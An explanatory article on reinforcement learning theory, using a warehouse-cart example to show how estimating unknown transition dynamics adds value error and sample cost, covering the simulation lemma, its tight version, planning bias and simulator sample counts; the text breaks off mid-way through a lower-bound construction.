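# Learning rewards when the transition dynamics are unknown: how estimating the model adds error and sample cost in reinforcement learning

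## Rewards, transitions and the ways to sample an environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner acts, its environment changes, and a number called the reward measures how good the action was. The learner's aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. If it knows the reward for every action in every situation, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation (the transition probabilities), it can compute the best rule without trying any actions. Often it knows neither and must estimate both from data, so errors in the two estimates combine. For small problems, there are fairly exact answers to how much estimating the transition probabilities adds to the error and to the number of samples needed.

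Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a cart moves around a warehouse floor divided into 20 cells (the states, S=20). At each step it pushes north, south, east or west (the actions, A=4), and the episode ends after ten steps (the horizon, H=10). The floor is slippery, so a push east from cell 7 might move the cart to cell 8 with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2. These probabilities are called the transitions, or dynamics, and are written P. Each push earns a reward r between 0 and 1, so an episode returns at most 10. The goal is to find a policy whose expected return is within ε=0.5 of the best possible, a margin equal to 5% of the maximum return of 10.

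A policy is a rule that picks a push for each cell and step, possibly at random. Its value is the expected total reward from a given cell onward. The occupancy measure d_h(s,a) is the probability that the cart, following the policy, is in cell s and makes push a at step h. As Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, write it, the value from the start of the episode is a plain weighted sum:

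value = Σ over h, s, a of d_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a)

For a fixed policy, transitions enter the formula only through d and rewards only through r. Suppose the only reward on the floor is 1, given for standing at the charger at step ten, and a policy gets there with probability 0.6. Its value is 0.6. A learner that estimates the reward at 0.9 but has the transitions right will compute 0.54, and one that has the reward right but overestimates the chance of slipping, and so expects to arrive half the time, will compute 0.5. The simulation lemma bounds the combined effect of the two errors on the computed value.

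In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) let P and r differ between steps of an episode. The cart then has 20·4·10 = 800 combinations of cell, push and step. Each combination has one unknown reward and 19 unknown probabilities, since the probabilities of the 20 next cells must sum to 1. That makes 800 unknown rewards and 15,200 unknown probabilities. This ratio is a poor guide to the number of samples needed, because a learner can find a good policy long before it estimates P accurately.

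In problems with no last step, a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and 1/(1−γ) serves as the effective horizon. With γ=0.9, the effective horizon is 10, the value again cannot exceed 10, and a reward seven steps away has a little less than half the weight of an immediate one.

### What the data tell about each unknown

The basic evidence about transitions is the observed next state. A record that the cart was in cell 7, was pushed east and ended up in cell 8 is one sample of P. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard estimate P̂ in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It is a table of frequencies, so if 38 of 50 pushes east from cell 7 ended in cell 8, P̂ puts that probability at 0.76. Their reward estimate r̂ is the average reward received for that push in that cell. For pushes that nobody has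 tried, they use placeholders that carry no information, spreading P̂ evenly over all states and setting r̂ to the lowest possible reward.

Evidence about the reward takes more forms. The learner may observe the reward itself, exactly or with noise. It may instead have only demonstrations, which are records of an expert's behaviour, and must infer a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. Usually many rewards would, and the set of all of them is called the feasible reward set. Or the learner may have preference labels, where a person marks the better of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Each label gives at most one bit of information and typically concerns the total reward over a trajectory, so the learner still has to work out which steps account for the preference.

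An episode may provide data about the transitions P, the rewards r, or both. Ten steps with observed rewards give ten samples of P and ten of r. In reward-free exploration, the setting of Ridel and Cohen, the learner observes only states and actions, so the same ten steps give no samples of r. Demonstrations that record next states also provide data about P, but only along the expert's routes. If the expert never drives into the wall, the demonstrations don't show what happens there. A preference label gives no information about P, but the two trajectories it compares do if they came from the real environment rather than being made up.

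### Three kinds of access

The way a learner can collect samples matters as much as their number. With a simulator, also called a generative model, the learner chooses any cell, push and step and receives a next state drawn from P. Chen and colleagues assume the reward is known, so their simulator returns only the next state. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the simulator also returns the reward or a noisy sample of it, so each call provides data for estimating both the reward and the transitions.

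A learner that acts in episodes cannot choose which cell to sample. A cart, for example, has to drive from its starting position to the cells it wants to learn about, over a floor whose slipperiness it does not yet know. Suppose that even the best policy reaches some far corner in only one episode out of 100. A simulator supplies 4,000 samples from that corner in 4,000 calls, while the cart needs about 400,000 episodes. However, a rough estimate of the corner's reward is enough, because that reward enters the value with a weight of at most 0.01 per step.

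With logged data, the learner can make neither choice. An earlier policy produced the records, the learner cannot add to them, and the effect of any push missing from the log stays unknown.

### From regret to a sample count

Theorists measure learners by sample complexity and regret. Sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices, or is needed, to output a policy with error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. A guarantee of this form is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Regret is the total value lost while learning, which over K episodes is the sum of the differences between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy in use. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, considers regret suitable where occasional mistakes are tolerable and the learner will run for a long time. He wants the (ε, δ) guarantee for a treatment policy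 that is learned from hospital records and must be certified before use.

A regret bound can be converted to a sample count. If we run the learner for K episodes and pick one of its K policies at random, that policy's expected error is the expected regret divided by K. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that if regret is at most f·K^(1−α), then about (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes are enough to reach an error of ε.

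For problems like the cart's, the best regret bound in Chen and colleagues is of order √(SAH³K). So f = √(20·4·1000) ≈ 283 and α = 1/2, and the count is

(f/ε)² = SAH³/ε² = 80,000/0.25 = 320,000 episodes.

The figure of 320,000 leaves out constants and logarithms, as such figures nearly always do, and these are not negligible. The simulator bound in the same monograph contains the factor log(HSA/δ), which is about 10 for the cart at δ=0.05, multiplied by a constant whose value is not stated. The figure is useful for comparing settings, but it is probably much too low as an estimate of the number of samples needed.

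The conversion also gives a weak confidence guarantee, because an expected error of 0.5 does not rule out a bad draw. The usual argument guarantees error ε with probability 1−δ only once the average regret is below εδ, a condition given in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At δ=0.1 the average regret must fall to 0.05, which raises the number of episodes a hundredfold, to 32 million. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/log(SAH), so the extra factor is absorbed into the logarithmic terms, but for the cart this means a failure probability of about 15 percent. Their simulator bound avoids the extra factor because it depends on δ only through a logarithm.

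According to *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, the conversion does not extend to instance-dependent regret bounds, which are smaller when the particular problem is easy. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves a version of the conversion for learners that play two policies at a time and receive a preference between them. This version holds with confidence 1−4δ, compared with 1−2δ for ordinary rewards.

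Converting a sample count back into regret gives a looser bound. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) considers a learner whose error exceeds ε in at most C/ε² rounds. Each of those rounds may add up to the full range of the value to the regret, and every other round may add up to ε. With the best choice of ε, the regret bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, which is worse than the square-root growth in the cart's bound. A guarantee that holds for every ε at once avoids most of this looseness, as Steier explains.

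### Episodes, transitions and states

The number of samples needed for the same guarantee can be counted in episodes or in transitions. An episode of the cart contains ten transitions, so 320,000 episodes are 3.2 million transitions. The simulator bound is already in transitions, and it requires H³/ε² = 4,000 for each of the 800 combinations, which is also 3.2 million in total. The two counts agree, but comparing 3.2 million with 320,000 without converting the units would make the simulator appear to need ten times as many samples.

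| Access and problem | Count, without constants and logarithms | Unit | The cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in episodes, P varies by step | SAH³/ε² | episodes | 320,000 |
| The same | SAH⁴/ε² | transitions | 3,200,000 |
| Simulator, P varies by step | SAH⁴/ε² | transitions | 3,200,000 |
| Simulator, discounted, P fixed, 1/(1−γ)=10 | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | transitions | 320,000 |

The first and last rows show the same digits, but the amounts of data differ tenfold. In the discounted problem, P stays the same throughout, so the learner can pool observations from different times. When P varies by step, the learner has to estimate it separately for each step, which adds the extra factor of H.

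There are also two conventions for counting states. S=20 is the number of cells available at each step. Some authors treat cell 7 at step three and cell 7 at step four as different states, which makes S=200. In their notation the bound for the cart is SAH²/ε², which gives 320,000 as before. Using S=20 in that formula gives 32,000, which is too low by a factor of ten.

The scale of the reward also needs checking. Ridel and Cohen mention work by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that caps the total reward of an episode at 1. On that scale, the cart's tolerance ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which raises 1/ε² from 4 to 400.

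### The known-dynamics case and lower bounds

The natural baseline for measuring the added difficulty of unknown transitions is the known-dynamics case, where the learner has the same problem and the same evidence about the reward, but also knows the true P. In the cart example, a learner with a simulator that returns noiseless rewards needs 800 calls to observe every reward, and the rest is computation. If the rewards are noisy, or if the learner has only demonstrations or preferences, even the baseline is a statistical problem.

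Chen and colleagues mostly study the case where r is known and P is not. A learner that knows both can compute the best policy without any samples, so all 320,000 episodes are needed because P is unknown. Chen and colleagues add that unknown rewards would change their results only slightly, but they mean rewards that the learner can observe. The opposite case is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with one state, where the learner has to learn only the noisy rewards.

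Comparisons with the baseline can easily mislead because an upper bound only shows how many samples are enough for one particular algorithm. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, there is some MDP of the given size on which it needs at least a certain number of samples. Suppose one theorem shows that 1,000 episodes are enough when P is known, and another shows that 100,000 are enough when P is unknown. The gap may reflect a real difficulty or a loose proof. Only a lower bound above 1,000 for the unknown case would show that not knowing P increases the number of episodes needed.

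Proofs often overstate the number of samples a procedure needs. Chen and colleagues analyse one procedure, which estimates the value of a fixed policy from simulator data, more than once. Their first proof requires samples of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) per state and the refined one 1/((1−γ)³ε²), which at an effective horizon of 10 is a bound ten times smaller. The bounds can differ more between papers. For reward-free exploration, Ridel and Cohen list upper bounds that fell from order H⁵ through H⁴ to H³ within about a year, a factor of 100 for the cart. They also prove that H³ is necessary when P varies by step, so the order in H cannot fall further in that case.

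A lower bound also supports the cart's figure of 320,000 episodes. Ridel and Cohen cite Domingues and colleagues (2021) for a proof that on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are necessary even when the learner plans for just one reward. This bound applies to the worst case over all MDPs of this size, so a particular warehouse floor may be far easier.

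## How reward error and transition error add up in the value of a policy

The policy in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 at the charger with probability 0.6, so its value is 0.6. A learner that estimates the reward at 0.9 and the cart's chance of arrival at 0.5 computes a value of 0.45, which is 0.15 too low. Alone, the reward error would lower the value by 0.06 and the transition error would lower it by 0.10. The joint error is slightly below their sum of 0.16 because the learner multiplies the reward error of 0.1 by its estimated chance of arrival, 0.5, instead of the true 0.6.

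The worst case over all MDPs follows the same pattern, but at long horizons a transition error can change the policy's value much more than a reward error of the same size.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma compares the value of a fixed policy in the real MDP with its value in the estimated one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between r and r̂ over all states and actions. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between P and P̂ over all states and actions, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across next states. For example, suppose a push east from cell 7 moves the cart with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place, but the model estimates these probabilities as 0.76 and 0.24. The L1 distance is then 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and half of this, 0.04, is the probability that the estimate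 puts in the wrong cell.

For a discounted problem, the lemma is

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²) for every state s,

where V is the policy's value in the real MDP and V̂ its value in the estimated one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a short proof. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. We write this equation for both MDPs, subtract one from the other, and add and subtract the term γ Σ P̂(s'|s)V(s'):

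V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s'|s) − P̂(s'|s)]·V(s') + γ Σ P̂(s'|s)·[V(s') − V̂(s')]

The reward difference is at most ε_R. Let D be the largest value error in any state. The last sum is an average of value errors, so it contributes at most γD. For the middle sum, note that P and P̂ both add up to 1, so we can subtract the same constant from every V(s') without changing the result. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and if we subtract the midpoint, no term is larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size. The middle sum is then at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)), which gives

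D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Solving for D gives the lemma.

We can also see from the proof why the transition term contains the horizon squared. An error in the reward affects only the step on which the cart collects it, and there are effectively 1/(1−γ) steps. An error in the transitions can also occur on each of those steps, but it puts the cart in the wrong cell. The cart may then lose everything it would have earned from that point on, which is up to another 1/(1−γ) for each unit of misplaced probability.

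For an episode of H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr give the corresponding bound Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_T/4. For the cart, this is 10ε_R + 22.5ε_T. The 22.5 is half the sum of the steps that remain after each push, 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45. The sum is halved because the misplaced probability is half the L1 distance.

The original lemma required much more accurate estimates. Kearns and Singh (2002) used it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to show that a learner can find a good policy with a number of actions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their version requires every reward and transition probability to be within about (ε/(N·T·G))² of its true value, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return. The square arises because their proof handles paths through very unlikely transitions separately and treats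 the errors on all other paths as percentages. With 20 states, 10 steps, a maximum return of 10 and ε = 0.5, each probability must be accurate to about 0.00000006, ignoring constants. The L1 version, with exact rewards, allows an ε_T of 0.022 for the same error.

### A bound that cannot be improved

Consider a problem with γ = 0.99, where the value can be at most 100, and errors ε_R = 0.05 and ε_T = 0.01. The simulation lemma bounds the value error by 5 + 49.5 = 54.5. (It pays to keep the two errors apart. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* also give a simpler bound that replaces both by the larger of the two, and here it comes to 500, five times the largest possible value.)

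Lobel and Parr show that 54.5 is still too high, because the recursive proof counts some of the probability more than once. It allows the estimate to misplace another ε_T/2 of the total probability at every step, even when much of the probability is already in the wrong place. After enough steps, the misplaced probability in the proof adds up to more than the total.

Their proof instead tracks the overlap between the real and estimated state distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. Two distributions at L1 distance ε_T have an overlap of 1 − ε_T/2. Each step preserves at least that fraction of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. With ε_T = 0.01, this is 37% after 200 steps. Adding up the L1 distances over the same 200 steps gives a bound of 2, which allows for no overlap.

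Now suppose that the real value is the higher one. Where the distributions overlap, the estimated reward is too low by at most ε_R per step. Outside the overlap, the estimate can miss at most the full reward of 1. With an overlap of m, the error on one step is at most

(1 − m) + m·ε_R = 1 − (1 − ε_R)·m.

Putting in (1 − ε_T/2)^t for m and adding up the discounted steps gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

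In the example this is about 36.5.

A two-state example reaches this bound exactly. In the real MDP, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives 0, and the cart never leaves the state it is in. In the estimated MDP, the good state gives only 0.95, and on each step the cart moves from it to the zero-reward state with probability 0.005. With a discount of 0.99, the good state's real value is 100 and its estimated value is 63.5. Lobel and Parr point out that the transition error acts like a lower discount factor. A discount of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance on each step that the rewards stop permanently. The transition error raises this chance to about 1.5%, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 67.

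The difference between the two bounds depends on how ε_T compares with 1−γ. For γ = 0.99 and exact rewards:

| ε_T | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr show that the simulation lemma is the best possible linear approximation to their bound near zero error. The two bounds therefore nearly agree when errors are small, and the horizon-squared factor reflects the actual worst case rather than a loose proof.

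### What "compounding" means here

In a finite MDP, the L1 distance between the predicted and real state distributions grows by at most ε_T per step and never exceeds 2, so model errors don't grow exponentially, although they are often said to compound. In the worst case, the resulting value error grows with the square of the horizon while ε_T is small compared with 1−γ. Once ε_T is no longer small by that measure, the value error grows only in proportion to the horizon, as the largest possible value does. Reward errors don't compound, because each one affects only its own step.

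The reward and transition errors also don't amplify each other. In the example with γ = 0.99, the tight bound is 5 for the reward error alone and 33.1 for the transition error alone. Together they give 36.5, which is 1.7 less than the sum. As with the charger, the bound counts the whole reward as lost where the estimate has already put the cart in the wrong state, so an error in the reward can't add to the loss there.

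Exponential growth is possible when states are positions in a continuous space and the error is a distance. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study this case for deterministic transitions. Their bound depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the output of a function can move when its input moves by a given amount. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be these constants for the transitions, the reward and the policy. The bound is

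ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)·ε_dyn / ((1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))),

where ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state. Take γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and a policy that ignores the state, so L_π = 0. With L_f = 1, small displacements need not grow, and the factor in front of ε_dyn is 90. With L_f = 1.1, a displacement can grow by 10% per step and the factor is 900. At a growth rate just above 11% discounting no longer keeps up, and the bound does not apply.

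Bounds of this kind usually overestimate the error. Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual error in 525 test problems. The bound held in all of them, and in a few the error came within 0.1% of it, but in the median problem the bound was about 65 times the actual error.

### Why planning can double the error

So far the policy has been fixed. A learner, however, will choose the policy that looks best in the estimated MDP, which we can call π̂, while the policy that is really best is π*. The loss from this choice is

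V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is at least as good as any other policy in the estimated MDP. Each of the other two brackets is the value error of one fixed policy, so the loss is at most twice the bound on that error, or 72.9 in the example with γ = 0.99.

The learner loses that much only if it undervalues the best policy and overvalues a bad one. Suppose the cart is in a cell where it can choose push A or push B. The other two states are a charger, which gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and a pit, which gives a reward of 0 on every step forever.

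| Push | MDP | Reward per push | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | real | 1 | always stays | 100 |
| A | estimated | 0.95 | stays, or falls into the pit with probability 0.005 | 63.5 |
| B | real | 0.41 | stays, or falls into the pit with probability 0.005 | 27.4 |
| B | estimated | 0.46 | stays, or reaches the charger with probability 0.005 | 63.9 |

The learner picks B, for a loss of 72.6, even though no reward estimate is off by more than 0.05 and no transition estimate is off by more than 0.01 in L1 distance. *Approximate Planning* shows that if the learner also fails to find the best policy in its estimated MDP, that shortfall adds to the loss.

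The loss can also be zero when the value error is large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation of when to replace an engine, with known rewards and transition probabilities estimated from data. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average value error was 0.50 and the simulation-lemma bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they fell to 0.036 and 1.02. In all 200 runs at every sample size, the policy computed from the estimates was the best one, because the errors were never large enough to change which action looked better.

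### Errors matter where the policy goes

The simulation lemma treats every state as if it contained the largest error and the policy spent all its time there. An exact formula shows what the lemma leaves out. For the cart it is

V̂ − V = Σ over h, s, a of d_h(s,a) · [ r̂_h(s,a) − r_h(s,a) + Σ over s' of (P̂_h(s'|s,a) − P_h(s'|s,a))·V̂_{h+1}(s') ],

where d is the occupancy measure in the real environment. The lecture slides *Model-based RL under the Generative Model Setting* prove the discounted version for known rewards. The argument resembles the proof of the simulation lemma, but it keeps the exact differences. On each step, the value error equals the error made on that step plus the average value error one step later, and we can repeat this until the episode ends. *Approximate Planning* has a mirror image of the formula for errors in both quantities, with visits counted in the estimated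 MDP and the real V in place of V̂.

In the charger example, the reward error contributes 0.6·(−0.1) = −0.06. The transition errors lower the estimated chance of arrival by 0.1, and the estimated value of arriving is 0.9, so they contribute (−0.1)·0.9 = −0.09. The total is −0.15, as before.

The formula applies the transition error to the value function, so confusing two cells matters only as much as their values differ. If the learner underestimates by 0.04 the chance that a push from cell 7 reaches cell 8, and the two cells are worth 5.5 and 6, the error is 0.04·0.5 = 0.02. The L1 bound allows for cell values that differ by the entire remaining return, which is 9 on the first step of the episode, so it would give an error of 0.04·9 = 0.36.

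Because d weights the errors, those in states the policy never visits contribute nothing. No policy reaches the far corner of the warehouse in more than one episode out of 100. If the learner is completely wrong about the corner but right about everything else, only those episodes are affected, so the value error is at most 0.01·10 = 0.1.

In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) use the fact that errors are often local. They bound the error of a multi-step prediction by the discounted sum of the one-step errors in the states the policy actually visits, and train the learner to predict this sum. The learner then relies on long predictions only where the sum is small. In a maze of four rooms, they gave it a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Their method did better than both learning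 without a model and a method that predicted equally far ahead everywhere, which diverged.

In planning, the loss depends only on errors in states that π* or π̂ visits in the real environment, as the lecture slides show. But the learner chooses π̂ using the same estimates, so the errors help to determine which states it visits. If the learner underestimates the value of going to a cell that π* never uses, it stays away and the error does no harm, but if it overestimates that value by enough, it goes there and the error can add to the loss.

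This produces a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. If four pushes are all worth 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate is about 5.5 on average. Planning repeats this choice at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode, so an inflated value for a late step also raises the estimates for earlier ones. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can occur even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

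In the example with four equal pushes, the learner expects too much but loses nothing. It does lose when some estimates are less precise than others. Suppose one push is worth 5 and the learner has tried it 1,000 times, giving a standard error of 0.05. Another push is worth 4.5, but the learner has tried it only ten times, so the standard error is 0.5. The worse push will look better about one time in six. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes optimisation as an adversarial search for such errors, which are most common where data are rare. It argues against evaluating a policy with the same estimated model that produced it.

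*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly negative answer to whether a model can be good enough to leave nothing to exploit. It calls a pair of transition models exploitable if some policy is better than another under the first model and worse under the second. When the policies under consideration include a continuous range in every direction, exploitability is unavoidable unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies equally good. With a finite set of policies it may be avoidable, but the paper finds no general guarantee. To limit the damage, the paper relaxes the definition to allow a tolerance and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how long the horizon can be before exploitation beyond that tolerance becomes possible.

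### Splitting the target error

To plan a project, we work backward from a target ε for the loss of the final policy to find how large ε_R and ε_T can be. For the cart, ε is 0.5.

1. Subtract whatever the planner may lose by not finding the best policy in the estimated MDP. The cart's problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the full 0.5 remains.
2. Halve the result, because of the factor of two for planning. The value error of any policy may be at most 0.25.
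3. Write down the weights from the simulation lemma, which gives 10ε_R + 22.5ε_T ≤ 0.25.
4. Divide the 0.25 between the two terms. An even split gives ε_R = 0.0125 and ε_T = 0.0056.
5. Check whether the tight bound leaves any room. For an episode of H steps it is H − (1−ε_R)·(2/ε_T)·(1 − (1−ε_T/2)^H), which comes to 0.2475 here. With errors this small, the refinement gains only 1%.

If the learner can observe the rewards exactly, the whole error allowance of 0.25 can go to the transitions, and ε_T can be as large as 0.011. Otherwise the best split depends on what the data cost. Timor and colleagues derive a rule for the case where each error falls as a power of the number of samples. The rule gives the best ratio of transition samples to reward samples in their setting, but it is easier to use in terms of money. If both errors fall at the same rate, the learner should spend on each estimate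 in proportion to its share of the remaining error.

Suppose both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as for averages and frequencies, and that transition data cost eight times as much as reward data for the same contribution to the value error. The best split then gives the transitions two thirds of the 0.25, so ε_T = 0.0074 and ε_R = 0.0083. This costs 25% less than the even split. The even split costs at most four times the minimum, so it is a reasonable default when the data costs are uncertain.

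With neural networks, the two errors can shrink at very different rates as data increases. In a synthetic control problem, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 9 but the transition error by a factor of only 1.3. Under their rule, a learner that splits its budget equally between the two should expect transitions to account for about nine tenths of the remaining error. The rule's accuracy also depends on how the errors are weighted. When the weights were worst-case Lipschitz constants, it overestimated the best ratio of transition samples to reward samples about 2,000-fold in a standard linear control problem. When the researchers instead measured how strongly the value responded to each error, the prediction was typically within about 5% on their nonlinear test problems. Those measurements may be impractical for large models.

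The tolerances in step 4 apply to every cell, including the far corner. We can instead learn nothing about the corner and set aside 0.1 of the 0.25 for it. The remaining 0.15 covers all the other cells, and splitting it evenly gives ε_R = 0.0075 and ε_T = 0.0033. These tolerances are 40% stricter, but the cart no longer needs the many episodes it would take to sample the corner.

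## Turning the two errors into sample counts when a simulator is available

We can convert a tolerance for the reward or transition error into a sample count once we know how fast an average approaches the true value. With a simulator the calculation is fairly simple, because the learner can choose how often to sample each pair of cell and push without driving the cart there. In the version of the cart's problem where P and r stay the same at every step and γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, values lie between 0 and 10, and there are 80 such pairs. The target for the final policy is again ε = 0.5.

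### The baseline: known transitions, noisy rewards

Suppose first that the learner knows P and has to estimate only the rewards. A reward error of ε_R changes the value of any policy by at most ε_R/(1−γ), and planning can double the loss. We therefore need 2ε_R/(1−γ) ≤ 0.5, so ε_R can be at most 0.025. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of n samples has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, which reaches 0.025 at n = 400. In general, this takes about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) samples per pair, and the total is

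SA/((1−γ)²ε²) = 32,000 simulator calls.

A standard error is only a typical error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of bounded numbers is likely to be from its mean. By this inequality, the learner needs about 6,500 samples per pair to keep all 80 averages within 0.025 of their means with 95% confidence. The formula omits the constant and the logarithm that account for the difference.

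No method can do much better. Consider a floor on which every push leaves the cart where it is. The learner knows this, so each cell is a separate multi-armed bandit with four arms, and the reward of the chosen push repeats for ten effective steps. To lose at most 0.5 in value, the learner must find, in each cell, a push whose reward is within 0.05 of the best. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) shows that finding one of n arms within η of the best takes on the order of n/η² samples, and cites a matching lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004). Setting n = A = 4 and η = (1−γ)ε, then summing over the S = 20 cells, gives SA/((1−γ)²ε²) again. If the rewards have no noise, one call for each push in each cell is enough, or 80 calls in total.

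### Estimating the transitions by counting

Now suppose the learner knows r but not P. It calls the simulator n times for each pair and uses the observed frequencies of the next cells as its estimate P̂. To plan, it needs the expected value of the next cell, which is the sum of P(s')·V(s') over all cells s'. We can bound the error in this number in two ways. Take one pair with 400 samples and 20 possible next cells.

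The first way bounds the L1 error of the whole distribution. Each frequency has a standard error of √(P(s')(1−P(s'))/n), and over S cells these add up to at most √(S/n) = √(20/400) ≈ 0.22. Half of this total is misplaced probability, each unit of which can change the expected value by up to 10, so the error is at most about 1.1.

The second way is to fix the value function V before drawing any samples. Each sampled cell then gives one number V(s') between 0 and 10, and the estimate is the average of 400 of these numbers. Their standard deviation is at most 5, so the standard error is at most 5/20 = 0.25, regardless of the number of cells.

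The L1 bound is larger because it covers all value functions at once, including those chosen after seeing the sampling errors. If all 20 next cells are equally likely, and we assign a value of 10 to every cell sampled more often than expected and 0 to the rest, the typical error is about 0.87. A learner that must be able to plan for any reward revealed later faces this harder problem, but a learner with one known reward does not.

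The difference grows with the number of cells. With 2,000 cells, √(S/n) is about 2.2, so the first bound is uninformative because the L1 distance can't exceed 2, while the second is still 0.25. With 20 cells, the second bound's advantage shrinks if the bounds must hold for all 80 pairs with 95% confidence. Standard inequalities then give 1.6 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

To use the second bound for the whole problem, we need a value function that doesn't depend on the samples. The optimal value function V* of the real MDP is one. The learner doesn't know V*, but as Even-Dar and colleagues point out, V* is not random, so a proof can apply Hoeffding's inequality to it. Let V̂* be the optimal value function of the counted model. For any pair, the difference between the real and the estimated value of making that push and acting optimally afterwards is

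γ Σ (P − P̂)·V* + γ Σ P̂·(V* − V̂*).

The second term is at most γ times the largest value error, as in the proof of the simulation lemma, so the total error is at most γ/(1−γ) = 9 times the largest error in the first sum. An error of 0.25 per pair gives a bound of 2.25, and an error of 1.1 per pair gives a bound of about 10, the largest possible value. Solving for n gives on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair.

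### Why the errors share one total variance

This count is still too high by a factor of the horizon, because it allows for a standard deviation of 5 in the value of the next cell at every step, which is impossible. If the first push decides whether the cart earns everything or nothing, no uncertainty about its total reward remains at the later pushes.

The effect is easiest to see in an undiscounted episode of ten steps. The return is between 0 and 10, so its variance is at most 25. When rewards have no noise, this variance is the sum of the expected variances of the next cell's value over the ten steps, so the average per step is at most 2.5. The sum of the ten standard deviations is largest when they are all equal, which gives 10·√2.5 ≈ 15.8. With 400 samples per pair, the typical errors of the ten steps therefore add up to at most 15.8/20 = 0.79. If every step could have a standard deviation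 of 5, they could add up to 50/20 = 2.5. The error bound is smaller by a factor of √10, so a tenth of the samples is enough to reach the same bound.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove the discounted version. They show that the variance of the return, like the value itself, can be written recursively, as the variance due to the next transition plus γ² times the expected variance from the next state onward. They replace Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the samples, with Bernstein's, which uses their variance and adds a term that shrinks as 1/n. The value error is then of order 1/((1−γ)^1.5·√n), so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair.

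| What the proof bounds | Calls, without constants and logarithms | The cart |
|---|---|---|
| L1 error of the whole distribution | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 64,000,000 |
| Error for one value function, from its range | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 3,200,000 |
| Error for one value function, from the shared variance | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 320,000 |
| Known transitions, noisy rewards | SA/((1−γ)²ε²) | 32,000 |

The first three rows describe the same procedure, which is to count and then plan. Only the proof differs.

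### Why the third power is necessary

Before Azar and colleagues' work, the best upper bound on the number of samples needed with a model estimated from transition counts grew with the fourth power of the horizon, and the best lower bound grew with the second. They proved upper and lower bounds that both grow with the third power. Their lower bound uses a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and repeats with probability p. Otherwise, the learner moves to a state where it stays forever and gets no reward. The value of the first state is 1/(1−γp).

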